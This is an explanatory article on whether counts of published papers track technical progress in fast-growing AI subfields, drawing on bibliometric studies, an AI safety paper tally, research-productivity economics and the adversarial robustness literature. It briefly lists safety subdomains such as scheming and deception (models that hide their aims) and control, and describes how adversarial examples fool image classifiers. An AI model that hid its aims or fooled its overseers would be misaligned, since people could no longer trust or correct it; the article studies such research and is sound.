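# Do publication counts track real progress in fast-growing AI subfields?

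## What a paper count measures and what counts as progress

A paper count is the number of papers on a topic that a stated method finds in a stated database for a stated period. Counting papers is part of bibliometrics, the statistical study of scientific publications. Its early practitioners wanted a tool for searching libraries or for writing the history and sociology of science. Martin (1996) recalls in *The Use of Multiple Indicators in the Assessment of Basic Research* that hardly anyone before the mid-1970s thought of using such figures to judge scientists' performance. Reports on AI now routinely include paper counts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey, puts the world's English-language AI publications at about 102,000 in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024. Its editors caution that volume does not measure quality.

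Readers often take fast growth in a field's papers as a sign that the field is getting closer to solving its problem. Three fast-growing subfields of AI are good test cases for this inference. Adversarial robustness research aims to keep a model's answers correct when someone alters the input to fool it. Deepfake detection means telling AI-made images, sound and video from genuine ones. Interpretability means working out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer.

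### How analysts make a count

A paper count depends on the database behind it. Scopus, the publisher Elsevier's commercial index, leans towards peer-reviewed work. The free server arXiv holds preprints, which authors post before review or instead of it, and a conference's proceedings hold only what its reviewers accepted. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, merges five sources into a corpus of more than 280 million articles. The same work often appears as both a preprint and a conference paper, so ETO has to identify duplicates. According to its *Documentation* of the corpus, ETO treats two records as one article if they match on two of four fields (title, abstract, reference list and digital identifier), or on one of those fields plus the year or the authors' surnames. It also checks for near-identical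 text from the same year. Without rules like these, a field whose authors publish everything twice would appear to produce twice as many papers.

Analysts then have to decide which papers belong to the topic, and the easiest way is a keyword search. Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, searched Scopus for "AI safety" or "safe AI" in titles, abstracts and keywords. They ended up with 608 documents from 1995 to June 2025, about 198 of them from 2024. The count is small because many people who work on the safety of AI systems use neither phrase.

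A trained classifier covers a wider range of papers. People label a sample by hand, and a program trained on those labels sorts the rest. ETO's staff read 2,806 titles and abstracts and marked each as AI safety or not. Second readers checked 256 of them and agreed with the first 75 per cent of the time, which gives an idea of how loosely defined the category is. When ETO checked the finished classifier against hand labels, 73.1 per cent of the papers it picked belonged in the category (its precision), and it picked 79.8 per cent of the papers that belonged (its recall). In *Still a drop in the bucket*, ETO used this classifier to count about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, about 2 per cent of AI research.

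Errors of that size need not distort a growth rate if they stay the same from year to year, but they may change. Some of the rules ETO used to train the classifier used publication year as a clue, so a little of the growth in its count could come from the rules. The gap between 608 and 45,000 is mostly due to different definitions. ETO wanted a category broad enough to cover most people's idea of AI safety, so it includes work on explaining, debiasing and stress-testing AI systems of any kind.

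Analysts can also sort papers by citation. ETO's Map of Science groups the world's papers into nearly 92,000 clusters of works that cite one another or use similar language, and analysts then include or exclude each cluster as a whole. The threshold for inclusion is a judgement call. ETO's *Documentation* for the Map counts a cluster as AI safety if at least a tenth of its recent articles carry that label, while Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023), in *Identifying AI Research*, required a majority before counting a cluster as AI.

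The best evidence on how much the method matters comes from Schoeberl and colleagues, who ran four methods of identifying AI research over the same 72 million publications: a keyword search, field labels from Microsoft's academic database, a classifier trained on arXiv's subject tags, and citation clusters. Together, the methods picked out 5 million papers, but all four picked out only about 595,000 of them, or roughly one in eight. The researchers also tested the methods on papers from the leading AI conferences, nearly all of which should count as AI research. The classifier found 81 per cent of them, the clusters 76, the keyword search 50 and the field labels 44. The share of papers with a Chinese affiliation also varied by method, from 35 to 44 per cent.

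Anyone who compares countries or institutions must also decide how to divide credit for a joint paper. Full counting credits each country or institution involved with a whole paper. Stanford HAI, for example, counts a paper by two authors in the United States and one in China once for each country. Fractional counting divides the paper among its authors, so the United States gets two thirds and China one third. Full counting makes the national totals add up to more than the number of papers, and the excess grows with collaboration. Under full counting, a country's count can rise because its scientists have joined larger teams.

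If a count rises from N₀ to N₁ in t years, its annual growth rate is (N₁/N₀)^(1/t) − 1 and its doubling time is t × ln 2 / ln(N₁/N₀). ETO's count of AI safety articles rose by 312 per cent between 2018 and 2023, a factor of 4.12. That is 33 per cent a year, or a doubling about every two years and five months. By the same formula, Stanford HAI's total for all of AI grew about 9 per cent a year from 2013 to 2024, which would double it in about eight years. Counts for the latest year or two are usually low, because databases take time to add new papers.

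### AI safety papers at three conferences

A 2026 count illustrates these choices. It covered all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A large language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes: AI safety, in the narrow sense of risks from advanced or misaligned systems; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers, or 4.2 per cent, in the safety class. Each of these was then assigned a subdomain and scored on a seven-point rubric for how central safety was to it.

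The yearly counts of safety papers at the conferences from 2019 to 2026 are 9, 26, 31, 48, 101, 370, 744 and 999. The rise is the product of a 4.4-fold increase in the papers the conferences accepted on all topics and a 25-fold increase in safety's share of them, from 0.3 to 8.3 per cent. The 2026 figure covers only ICLR and ICML, so the doubling time should be calculated only through 2025. The count rose from 9 to 744 in those six years, doubling about every eleven months. That estimate is uncertain because it starts from only nine papers, and growth was uneven. The count took more than two years to double from its 2020 level, then more than tripled between 2023 and 2024. From 2019 to 2023, the years that overlap with ETO's series, the conference papers doubled about every 14 months, twice as fast as ETO's broader category.

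| Subdomain | Papers, 2019–2026 | What the work is about |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | How a model's inner workings produce its answers |
| Alignment training | 457 | Training models to act as people intend |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | Right answers on inputs altered to fool the model |
| Red-teaming | 286 | Attacking models to find their failures |
| Safeguards | 199 | Filters and other barriers to misuse |
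| Scalable oversight | 164 | Supervising work that people cannot easily check |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | Tests for abilities that could do grave harm |
| Monitoring | 53 | Watching running systems for signs of trouble |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | Risks from many AI systems acting together |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | Models that hide their aims |
| Agent foundations | 27 | Theory of goal-directed systems |
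| Policy and governance | 26 | Rules and institutions |
| Control | 9 | Limiting the harm an untrustworthy model can do |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 | What is likely to happen, and what to do first |
| Model organisms | 5 | Models with a deliberate flaw, for study |
| Biorisk | 3 | Help with biological weapons |
| AI welfare | 2 | Whether AI systems have interests of their own |

The top four subdomains account for almost three quarters of the papers. Adversarial robustness was the largest in the early years, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Deepfake detection has no row of its own, so counting its papers requires a separate search.

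Most of the growth came from outside the organisations that exist to do or fund safety research. The people who compiled the count searched the papers' full texts for a list of such organisations, fellowship programmes and funders. They found a link to at least one in five of the nine safety papers from 2019 and in 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text they could retrieve, so about 85 per cent of the added papers had no such link. Researchers elsewhere may have taken up safety problems, or they may have continued their existing work and begun to describe it in terms that a language model classifies as safety, which would raise the count with no change in effort. Probably both happened, and a classifier given only titles and abstracts cannot separate them.

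Paper counts also depend on how credit is assigned. Google DeepMind has 42 papers if only the organisation that led the work gets credit, and 107 if any affiliation counts.

The count leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, where a large part of safety research appears. We can therefore learn a good deal about conferences from its nine papers on control, but little about how much control research exists. The line between safety and neighbouring classes is unclear, and the search for organisations missed perhaps a tenth of the links. The count also doesn't rate how relevant each paper is to the gravest risks from AI. The researchers wanted to add such a rating, but they found that language models did it poorly and human judges sometimes disagreed.

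### Activity, output and progress

Even if someone fixed all of that, the result would still be a number of papers, which few people care about for its own sake. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, which counts what AI companies publish, describes its result as an accurate measurement of something whose link to the real question is doubtful.

The standard way of putting this difficulty comes from *Assessing Basic Research* (Martin and Irvine, 1983), which compared four radio astronomy observatories. Ben Martin and John Irvine, of the Science Policy Research Unit at the University of Sussex, had set out in the late 1970s to judge what Britain had got for its spending on large laboratories.

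Martin later restated the distinctions behind that work. Scientific activity is the use of inputs such as researchers, money, support staff and equipment. Production is the results those inputs create, both in publications and in less formal exchanges between scientists. Progress is the extent to which the activity contributes substantively to knowledge. Paper counts measure production reasonably well but progress much less well, because they weight every paper equally, while most papers add very little to knowledge and a few add a great deal.

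Martin and Irvine called measures like the paper count partial indicators. Progress affects the count, but so do other things, such as a field's publishing habits or an employer that promotes people for long lists of papers. Martin argues that nobody may assume these other influences are small, or that they cancel out over large groups or long periods. Researchers have to check this with evidence in each case.

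Their remedy was to use several partial indicators on closely matched groups and to trust the result only where the indicators agreed. For the four observatories, papers per researcher, citations per paper, the number of highly cited papers and the opinions of other astronomers gave fairly consistent results. This is evidence in favour of counting, but it concerns similar groups compared side by side, with allowance for their size. A forecaster looking at AI safety in 2019 and 2026 is comparing nine papers with 999, on a different mix of subjects and by a largely different set of people, and the radio astronomy study does not show that such a comparison is valid. Even specialists have not found Martin's advice easy to follow. Of 121 empirical papers that he examined from the journal *Scientometrics*, 72 used publication counts and 49 relied on a single type of indicator.

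### From more papers to a nearer solution

AI researchers can compare their methods on benchmarks, which radio astronomers lacked. A benchmark is a fixed test set with a scoring rule. The record score is the best published result on a benchmark at a given date. Tracking record scores is not enough to judge a subfield's progress, because "progress" can mean at least three things here, and a benchmark directly measures only the weakest of them.

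A new spam filter sets a higher record score if it correctly sorts 99 per cent of a shared set of 10,000 emails, when the previous best managed 98. An outside group may then test the filter on mail it collected itself, or on spam written to get past it. This is a re-evaluation, an independent test of a published method under conditions its authors did not choose. If the filter keeps its lead, its score survives re-evaluation. The problem is solved in use when people who install the filter stop getting spam, even after spammers adapt. Only a lasting gain of this kind, on the problem the subfield exists to solve, is technical progress in the full sense. ETO's definition of AI safety research reflects a similar concern, that results in a development setting may not carry over to the real world. Under ETO's rules of thumb, a paper is less likely to count as safety research if benchmark gains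 are the main evidence of its value.

Readers who take a growing number of papers as a sign that a problem is closer to being solved are relying on four premises, usually without noticing. Spam filters can illustrate how each premise could fail.

1. *Papers reflect distinct attempts on the problem.* A laboratory tests one filter on English, French and German mail and publishes three papers. The count goes up by three and the number of ideas by one. More generally, a field can gain papers simply because it gains authors.
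2. *Attempts yield advances.* Twenty groups try twenty new designs, and none of them beats a ten-year-old filter once somebody tunes the old one with equal care.
3. *Advances raise measured scores.* A researcher works out why filters fail on mail from unfamiliar senders. The benchmark contains no such mail, so nobody's score moves.
4. *Higher scores mean the problem is nearer solution.* All the spam in the test set happens to date from one year and all the genuine mail from another. The filters learn to read the date, scores climb towards 100 per cent, and inboxes fill up as before.

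The inference needs all four premises, but when one fails, the numbers don't always overstate progress. The researcher who explained the trouble with unfamiliar senders, for example, made an advance that didn't show up in any score. The following sections test how often each premise fails and by how much, starting with broad studies of whether paper counts predict progress at all.

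## How to test whether paper counts predict progress, and what broad tests have found

The four premises show where paper counts can fail to track progress, but a more direct test is whether growth in papers comes before technical progress in real subfields. Much of the statistical literature on AI research can't settle this because it contains no separate measure of progress. Tang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations*, define the speed of AI innovation as how soon the next preprint appears. By that definition, innovation was over 148 times faster in 2019 than in 1994, regardless of any benchmark results. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, used 106,622 conference papers to compare five subfields on twelve indicators covering citations, collaboration and authors. None of the indicators measures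 whether a new method works better than an old one.

### Why a high correlation proves little

An analyst with a paper count and a benchmark score will probably start by plotting them together. Suppose a subfield publishes 100, 140, 196, 274 and 384 papers in five successive years, growing 40 per cent a year, while the record score on its benchmark rises from 50 to 53, 56, 59 and 62. The correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two series follow a straight line, is about 0.98.

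This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the score rose by three points every year, whether the subfield published 140 papers or 384. A forecaster who knew nothing about the papers and predicted three more points each year would have been right every time, so knowing the count could not have improved the forecast. If anything, each paper seems to have contributed less over time, since the subfield gained 2.1 points per hundred papers in the second year and 0.8 in the fifth.

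The correlation is high only because paper counts and benchmark scores both rise over time, and almost any two rising series will correlate. Record scores make the problem worse, because a record cannot fall even when new methods do badly. So nearly every subfield with a growing literature and a benchmark will show a strong positive correlation, even if its new papers contribute nothing.

### A test that a paper count could fail

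It helps to compare changes instead of levels. In the example, the gain is 3 points and the number of papers grows by 40 per cent every year. Because neither varies, these five years can't show whether faster growth in papers brings bigger gains.

A second invented subfield shows what a useful count would look like. It publishes 100, 110, 165, 182 and 254 papers in five successive years, growing by about 10, 50, 10 and 40 per cent. Its record scores over the same years are 47, 50, 51, 56 and 57, and then 61 in the sixth year. The record score rises in proportion to the previous year's growth in papers: by 1, 5, 1 and 4 points. A forecaster who noticed this could predict the next gain almost exactly, while one who always predicted the average gain would miss by one to two points each year. Yet over the first five years, paper counts and record scores correlate at 0.91, which is lower than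 in the subfield where the count was useless.

Papers may also follow success instead of producing it, because a striking result draws newcomers who write papers. The analyst should therefore test whether growth in papers comes before the gains, trying delays of one, two or three years, and should also test the opposite order. If last year's gain predicts this year's papers better than last year's papers predict this year's gain, the count mostly reflects enthusiasm about earlier results.

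The count also has to beat a forecast that ignores it. One simple way to set this up is the equation

gain this year = a + b × (gain last year) + c × (growth in papers last year)

where a, b and c are numbers estimated from the data. A forecaster who ignores papers sets c to zero. The analyst estimates both versions on the earlier years, uses each to forecast the later years, and compares the errors. The later years have to stay out of the estimation, because an extra term always fits past data at least as well, even if it is pure noise. If the version with papers has smaller errors on the years it has not seen, the count is a leading indicator, meaning a measure that moves before the outcome and improves a forecast of it. The same test applies to any rival measure, such as those that analysts derive from networks of patents.

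The forecast without papers should be strong, because beating a weak one is little evidence that paper counts help. *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (2023) offers a candidate, a model that predicts future benchmark records from past records alone, assuming that improvements shrink in a regular way as records accumulate. The model beat a forecast of no improvement. According to *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Epoch AI's summary of its own research, the model implies that about one in fifty improvements is more than ten times the size of recent ones. A paper count that helped predict those rare jumps would be valuable even if it didn't improve the forecast in ordinary years.

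A single subfield provides perhaps ten yearly observations, too few to estimate much, so the test needs several subfields. The analyst should choose them before looking at their scores and include some that stalled, because otherwise the sample will consist of famous successes. Ten subfields over ten years still provide fewer than a hundred independent observations, because a new chip or model design can lift many subfields at once.

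The answer can also depend on how the analyst measures gains on a benchmark. Going from 50 to 51 per cent correct and going from 98 to 99 are both gains of one point, but the second halves the remaining errors. Near the top of a benchmark, the analyst has to decide in advance whether to count points or the share of errors removed.

### The CSET study of three subfields

In *Measuring AI Development*, a report from ETO's parent, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Clark, Miller and Gelles (2021) compared paper counts with benchmark scores. They wanted to give policymakers a routine way to check whether a surge of research was producing better systems. They studied re-identification (recognising the same person or vehicle in footage from different cameras), speaker recognition (identifying who is talking by their voice) and image synthesis (generating realistic pictures,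 including deepfakes).

For each topic, they picked 10 to 20 "seed papers", mostly well-known works from different years that together covered the topic's main elements. They then found the citation cluster in the Map of Science that held the most seeds. If nearly all the seeds were in that cluster, they treated it as the topic and counted its papers. Finally, they read the cluster's literature, found a benchmark its researchers shared, and compiled the leading scores and their dates by hand.

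This worked well for two topics. Of the 14 seed papers on re-identification, 12 fell into one cluster, and all 15 on speaker recognition fell into another. The re-identification cluster grew from 27 papers in 2010 to 799 in 2020, an average of 40 per cent a year. The speaker recognition cluster grew from 26 to 370, which the report gives as 33 per cent a year. Clark and colleagues put the growth of all AI research at 27 per cent a year, but their own chart shows AI papers rising from 141,000 to 271,000 over the decade, or about 7 per cent a year. Both topics grew faster than AI research as a whole on either figure.

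MSMT17, the benchmark for re-identification, was a dataset made from 180 hours of video from 15 cameras. Its score, mean average precision, rises as a system ranks the right matches nearer the top of its list. VoxCeleb, the benchmark for speaker recognition, was a dataset of celebrity voice recordings. Its measure is the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where a system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects speakers equally often.

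| Re-identification | Precision (higher is better) | Speaker recognition | Error rate (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | 34.0 | June 2017 | 7.80% |
| August 2019 | 60.8 | June 2018 | 4.19% |
| September 2020 | 62.7 | May 2019 | 3.22% |
| February 2021 | 67.3 | October 2019 | 2.87% |
| March 2021 | 69.4 | October 2020 | 0.56% |
| | | September 2021 | 0.52% |

The researchers concluded that rapid growth in both literatures had translated into major gains in performance. The gains are real, and the study did well to look at performance at all. But its paper counts begin in 2010, while both datasets date only from 2017 and its first re-identification score is from 2018. Because the study has counts but no scores for most of the decade, it can't show whether growth in papers came before the gains.

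In the years that overlap, gains in scores don't closely follow the number of papers. Re-identification gained 26.8 points in the first eleven months, 1.9 in the next thirteen and 6.7 in the six months after that, while the number of papers levelled off in 2020. A weak starting point probably explains part of the first gain, since the 2018 score came from the institutions that had built the dataset. In speaker recognition, the error rate fell by 80 per cent between October 2019 and October 2020, but by only 7 per cent in the following eleven months. Five or six scores per topic are too few to draw further conclusions.

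Clark and colleagues suggest a common cause for much of this. Research on both topics took off after the advances in deep neural networks of the early 2010s, which arrived together with more data and computing power. Those advances could have both raised the scores and attracted researchers. They also found similar improvements in broader areas. Systems quickly reached very high scores on ImageNet, a test of image classification, and on GLUE, a set of language tasks whose creators soon had to replace it with a harder one. If scores were climbing across AI, a forecaster could have predicted better re-identification without counting the papers on it.

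The method failed at the counting stage for image synthesis. Five of the 12 seed papers lay outside the best cluster, and relevant work was spread over clusters about facial recognition, deepfake detection and other subjects. The best cluster also included many papers on generative adversarial networks, pairs of neural networks trained against each other, which have many uses besides making images. It included work on generative grammar, a topic in linguistics, as well. The researchers left image synthesis out of their counts and suggested combining several clusters in future.

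Image synthesis clearly progressed too, as the same report shows with generated faces from 2014 to 2019 that go from crude to lifelike. Two of the study's three topics therefore had rising paper counts and rising benchmark scores, while the third had obvious progress but no usable count. These cases show that a count and a benchmark can be assembled for a compact topic whose researchers cite one another and share a test. They cannot show that counts predict gains, because the study has no topic where papers multiplied but scores did not improve, and none where scores rose without growth in papers. If, for example, nine in ten subfields with a growing literature and a new benchmark see their record improve, two such subfields chosen at random would both improve about 81 per cent of the time, whether or not the papers mattered.

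### Research productivity

Economists who study innovation start from the other end. They treat research effort as a cost, and ask how much progress each unit of it buys. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split long-run growth into two factors:

growth rate of a technology = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Research productivity is the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. That number is research spending divided by a researcher's wage, or how many people the money could have hired. The best-known case is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. That doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributes less than an eighteenth as much to the growth rate.

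In one of their cases, Bloom and colleagues use paper counts to measure research effort, whereas Tang and colleagues use them to measure innovation. Clancy explains in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, a review of this research, that Bloom and colleagues measured medical effort by the number of publications or clinical trials on each disease, and progress by the years of life saved. In some periods, mostly before 1990, steady effort brought steady or even growing gains. Over the long run, though, it took more and more papers or trials to save the same number of years, so a growing literature on a disease was not a sign of faster progress.

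A more general version of the idea is the idea production function, an equation that links research input to the growth of a technology. The form that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use comes from the economist Charles Jones:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is the level of the technology, I is the research input, and the left-hand side is the growth rate of A. The number θ sets the overall scale. The exponent β describes how much harder progress becomes as the technology improves. If β is above zero, the same effort yields a smaller growth rate as A rises. The exponent λ describes how the growth rate changes when more people work at once. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. If it is below 1, researchers partly duplicate or obstruct one another's work. If it is zero, their number makes no difference.

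When input and technology both grow at steady rates, the left-hand side is constant, so the right-hand side must be constant too. That happens only if λ times the growth rate of I equals β times the growth rate of A. It follows that

r = λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of I)

where r is the returns to research. With r equal to 1, every doubling of research input eventually brings one doubling of the technology. The equation also gives a forecaster something definite about a count that stops growing. If I stays constant and β is above zero, the technology keeps improving but its growth rate fades. A growing research effort can thus be what it takes to keep progress steady, and steady progress alongside a growing literature is what the model leads one to expect.

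Critics argue that the falling ratios may understate what researchers achieve. Corn researchers, for example, may work on drought or pests as well as yield, and a measure based only on yield would not fully capture that work. Clancy agrees but doubts that the effect is large enough to explain the decline. Research on corn has grown 6- to 20-fold, depending on the measure, so the share devoted to raising yields would have to have fallen by 83 to 95 per cent.

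An essay published by the OECD explains that steady effort on crops has sometimes produced steady absolute gains in yield, with the growth rate falling only because the base keeps rising. Some economists see no slowdown in that. Clancy gives the example of cooks who invent one recipe a year, so their collection grows by 10 per cent a year when they have ten recipes and by 1 per cent when they have a hundred. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* offers a broader rebuttal of the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. But if progress per researcher changes over time, whatever the cause, forecasts cannot treat a count of researchers or papers as a fixed measure of progress.

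### Estimates for machine learning and software

Tamay Besiroglu's 2020 master's thesis applied this approach to machine learning. According to Clancy, Besiroglu measured research effort by the number of different people who published on each topic, and progress by standard benchmarks, including 56 for computer vision. The number of computer vision authors grew about tenfold, but progress on the benchmarks did not visibly speed up. Besiroglu found the same for natural language processing and for machine learning on graphs (networks of linked items).

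Erdil, Besiroglu and colleagues later estimated the returns to research for four kinds of software. They measured output as efficiency, meaning how much less computation or data a program needs to reach the same performance. They again measured input as the number of different people who wrote papers on the topic, this time using the open database OpenAlex. The doubling times for authors in the table follow from their simple ratios of growth rates, while the returns come from a fuller statistical model.

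| Domain | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Authors doubled every | Returns to research, r (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 13 months | 1.4 (0.8–2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 18 months | 1.6 (0.5–3.7) |
| Solvers for logic puzzles (SAT) | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 8 years | 3.5 (1.3–6.9) |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6 years | 10 years | 1.1 (0.2–3.1) |

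This is about the best evidence that counts carry some information about progress. Across the four domains, the faster the number of authors grew, the faster efficiency improved. But four domains would rank in the same order on both measures by chance one time in 24, and the two fastest domains both belong to the deep-learning boom, in which cheaper computing helped everyone. Erdil and colleagues list growing computing power for experiments among the factors that a count of researchers can leave out.

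The ranges in the table are wide because each domain supplies a single observation, the total improvement over the period. The researchers therefore could not test whether the number of authors mattered. They had to assume that the equation holds and find which values of its exponents fit. Defining a new field narrowly also tends to lower the estimated returns, because the input starts from a small base and grows much faster than under a broad definition. Nothing in the data shows which definition is right.

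Where they had enough data, Erdil and colleagues compared the equation with one that ignores research input, by setting λ to zero. They first tried this on the whole US economy from 1948 to 2014, with the overall efficiency of production as the technology. The test could not rule out that the number of researchers had no influence. One reason is the problem from the opening example. The number of researchers and the level of technology were so closely correlated (0.974) that the data could hardly separate their effects. As a rule of thumb, a correlation of ρ reduces the effective number of observations from n to about n × (1 − ρ²), so the 67 years of data count as about three observations. By the same rule, the five years in the opening example count as less than a fifth of one observation.

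Research input predicted progress better in computer chess. Stockfish is an open-source chess program whose contributors test every proposed change by having versions of the program play each other. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of its strength between 2013 and 2024, and used the number of tests contributors ran per day as the input. They fitted the equation with and without the input to the first 80 per cent of the data, then used both versions to predict the remaining 20 per cent. The version with the input gave the unseen data about 16 times the probability that the other version did.

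This is close to the test described earlier in this section, and the input passed by a modest margin. The researchers call the evidence weak, partly because contributors may run more tests when they have promising ideas, in which case the ideas cause both the tests and the gains. They also chose the 80 per cent cut-off so that the data used for fitting would include a sudden leap in 2020, when Stockfish's developers added a small neural network. The input was also a count of tests, which are much more alike than papers are.

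The chess data also show that a simple ratio of growth rates can overstate the returns to extra effort. Stockfish's efficiency grew 55 per cent a year and its daily tests grew 23 per cent, so dividing the first rate by the second gives returns of 2.4, about three times the full model's estimate of about 0.8.

### Citations per paper at the big AI conferences

The studies so far measure progress by scores or efficiency. Ma, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?*, a study from December 2025, looked for signs of dilution in citations. They collected 60,406 full-length papers from seven leading conferences on AI and language processing between 2014 and 2024, and proposed a measure called Quality–Quantity Elasticity, or QQE:

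QQE in year t = (C_t / C_(t−1)) / (N_t / N_(t−1))

QQE is (C_t / C_{t−1}) / (N_t / N_{t−1}), where N_t is the number of papers a conference accepted in year t and C_t is the number of citations its papers received that year. A value above 1 means that citations grew faster than papers. In 2024, ICLR accepted 1.435 times as many papers as the year before and received 1.317 times as many citations, so its QQE was 0.92. The researchers added a minus sign for any year in which a conference accepted fewer papers than the year before, so a negative QQE does not mean that citations fell.

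Ma and colleagues found that QQE declined over the decade at all seven conferences. To check whether a shift between topics explained the decline, they had a language model sort the papers into nine fields and calculated, for each field, the Spearman correlation between the yearly number of papers and QQE. This coefficient equals −1 if ranking the years by number of papers gives exactly the reverse of ranking them by QQE. It was negative in all nine fields and statistically significant in all but AI foundations and theory (−0.46). The significant coefficients ranged from −0.67 in computer vision to −0.95 in reinforcement learning. The category that includes interpretability grew from 21 papers in 2014 to 938 in 2024 and had a coefficient of −0.87. Ma and colleagues conclude that extra papers bring diminishing returns in scholarly impact.

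Most of that decline may come from how the measure is built. C_t counts citations to every paper the conference has published since 2014, so the number of papers that can be cited starts small and grows each year. If a conference accepted 100 papers every year and each earned ten citations a year indefinitely, it would receive 1,000 citations in 2014, 2,000 in 2015 and 3,000 in 2016. Its QQE would be 2.0 in 2015, 1.5 in 2016 and 1.1 in 2024, although the quality of its papers had not changed. If the conference grew by 25 per cent a year instead, QQE would fall from 1.8 in 2015 to 1.02 in 2024, and its rank correlation with the number of papers would be exactly −1. Correlations near −0.9 are therefore to be expected even if paper quality is constant.

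This explanation fits values below 1, such as ICLR's in 2024, less well, because the imaginary conferences never drop below 1. But papers collect few citations in the year they appear. When a conference suddenly accepts many more papers, N rises immediately and the citations come later, so QQE falls even if the new papers are as good as the old ones.

Other figures in the study depend less on the formula, because they compare each year's papers over a one-year citation window. At IJCAI, a general AI conference, the share of papers with no citations rose from 16 per cent in 2020 to nearly half in 2024. But at NeurIPS, which grew from 412 papers in 2014 to 4,036 in 2024, average and median citations stayed comparatively stable.

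None of this measures technical progress. Citations record how much attention researchers pay to one another's work, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that citations may reflect a topic's short-term popularity more than its lasting contribution. Citations also depend on the number of papers in a field. Each new paper cites others, so ten times as many papers produce roughly ten times as many references, and the average paper can be cited as often as before whether or not the field is any closer to solving its problem.

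## Adversarial robustness: thousands of papers and a slowly rising score

Adversarial robustness is better suited than most AI subfields to comparing paper counts with progress, because one researcher kept a list of its papers for years and its best-known benchmark has used the same rules since 2020.

Image classifiers are programs that give a picture a label such as "cat" or "truck". Since about 2013, researchers have known that an attacker can fool these programs by making small changes to a picture's pixels, often too small for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example, and a defence is any method meant to keep the labels correct despite such changes.

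### How researchers score a defence

The usual test set is CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, with 10,000 photographs set aside for testing. A computer stores each one as 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255. The attacker may raise or lower every number by up to 8, about 3 per cent of the range. According to *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), researchers report results under this limit more often than under any other the leaderboard offers. With all the numbers divided by 255, the definition is

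robust accuracy = share of test images x for which f(x + δ) = y for every δ with all |δᵢ| ≤ 8/255

Here f is the classifier, y is the correct label and δ is the list of 3,072 changes. An ordinary classifier labels 94.78 per cent of the unaltered test images correctly, but its robust accuracy is zero.

Robust accuracy is hard to measure mainly because its definition covers every permitted change to an image, and nobody can try them all. Testers instead run an attack, a program that searches for a change that fools the classifier. An image counts as lost if the attack finds one and as safe if it doesn't, even though a better search might have succeeded. Measured robust accuracy can therefore be too high but never too low.

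Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues run *RobustBench*, the public leaderboard for this test. When they set it up, there were already more than 3,000 papers on the topic, but it was still often unclear which defences worked. They test every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. They exclude some designs, such as classifiers that make random choices while labelling, because these often hinder the attack without making the classifier much more robust. Anyone with a stronger attack can submit a lower score for a model on the leaderboard.

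Their user guide shows how much a model's score depends on the attack. On the same 50 images, the model that held the record in 2019 scores 58 per cent under one common attack and 52 per cent under two of AutoAttack's four attacks.

### Two series side by side

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher now at Anthropic, kept the list of papers. His reading guide for newcomers, last updated in November 2019, counted more than 1,000 papers on it (Carlini, 2018). Updates to the list stopped in September 2025, when it had 13,697 papers, according to Waseda University's *New pages*.

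The table shows the main steps in the CIFAR-10 record over the same period, taken from the list of models that Croce and colleagues publish. It omits gains of about half a point or less during 2020.

| Date | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% |
| October 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% |
| March 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% |
| February 2023 | 70.69% | 93.25% |
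| Later in 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% |

The list grew by about 12,700 papers while the record rose by 14.2 points, or 1.1 points per thousand papers. Some sources put the 2024 record at 75.28 per cent, which would raise the rate to 1.2, but that figure has probably not held up under re-evaluation.

Both ratios are crude. On ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, attacks may change each pixel by at most 4/255, and the best listed model's score rose from 29.2 per cent in 2019 to 59.7 per cent. Dividing that gain by the same 12,700 papers gives 2.4 points per thousand, twice the CIFAR-10 figure. Progress can also be measured by counting failures instead of points. The best model failed on 40.5 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images in 2019 and 26.3 per cent in 2024, a drop of about a third.

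The paper count is an even weaker part of the ratio. Carlini called his list unfiltered, and many of its papers never aimed to raise this score. Researchers at Waseda University have continued the list since September 2025, using a program trained on Carlini's 13,697 entries to recognise similar papers. The program ranks a paper from the list above one from outside it 99.8 per cent of the time, and it keeps any paper it scores at 40 per cent or higher. Its selections for August 2026 suggest how broad the list is. They include attacks on malware detectors, robots, speech software and, increasingly, language models, as well as a paper on detecting machine-written Hindi, Telugu and Tamil, which has little to do with adversarial examples.

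The average also hides that the record did not change for almost two years after March 2021 and then rose four points in one step. The test of changes described earlier would need yearly counts of defence papers alone rather than two totals six years apart.

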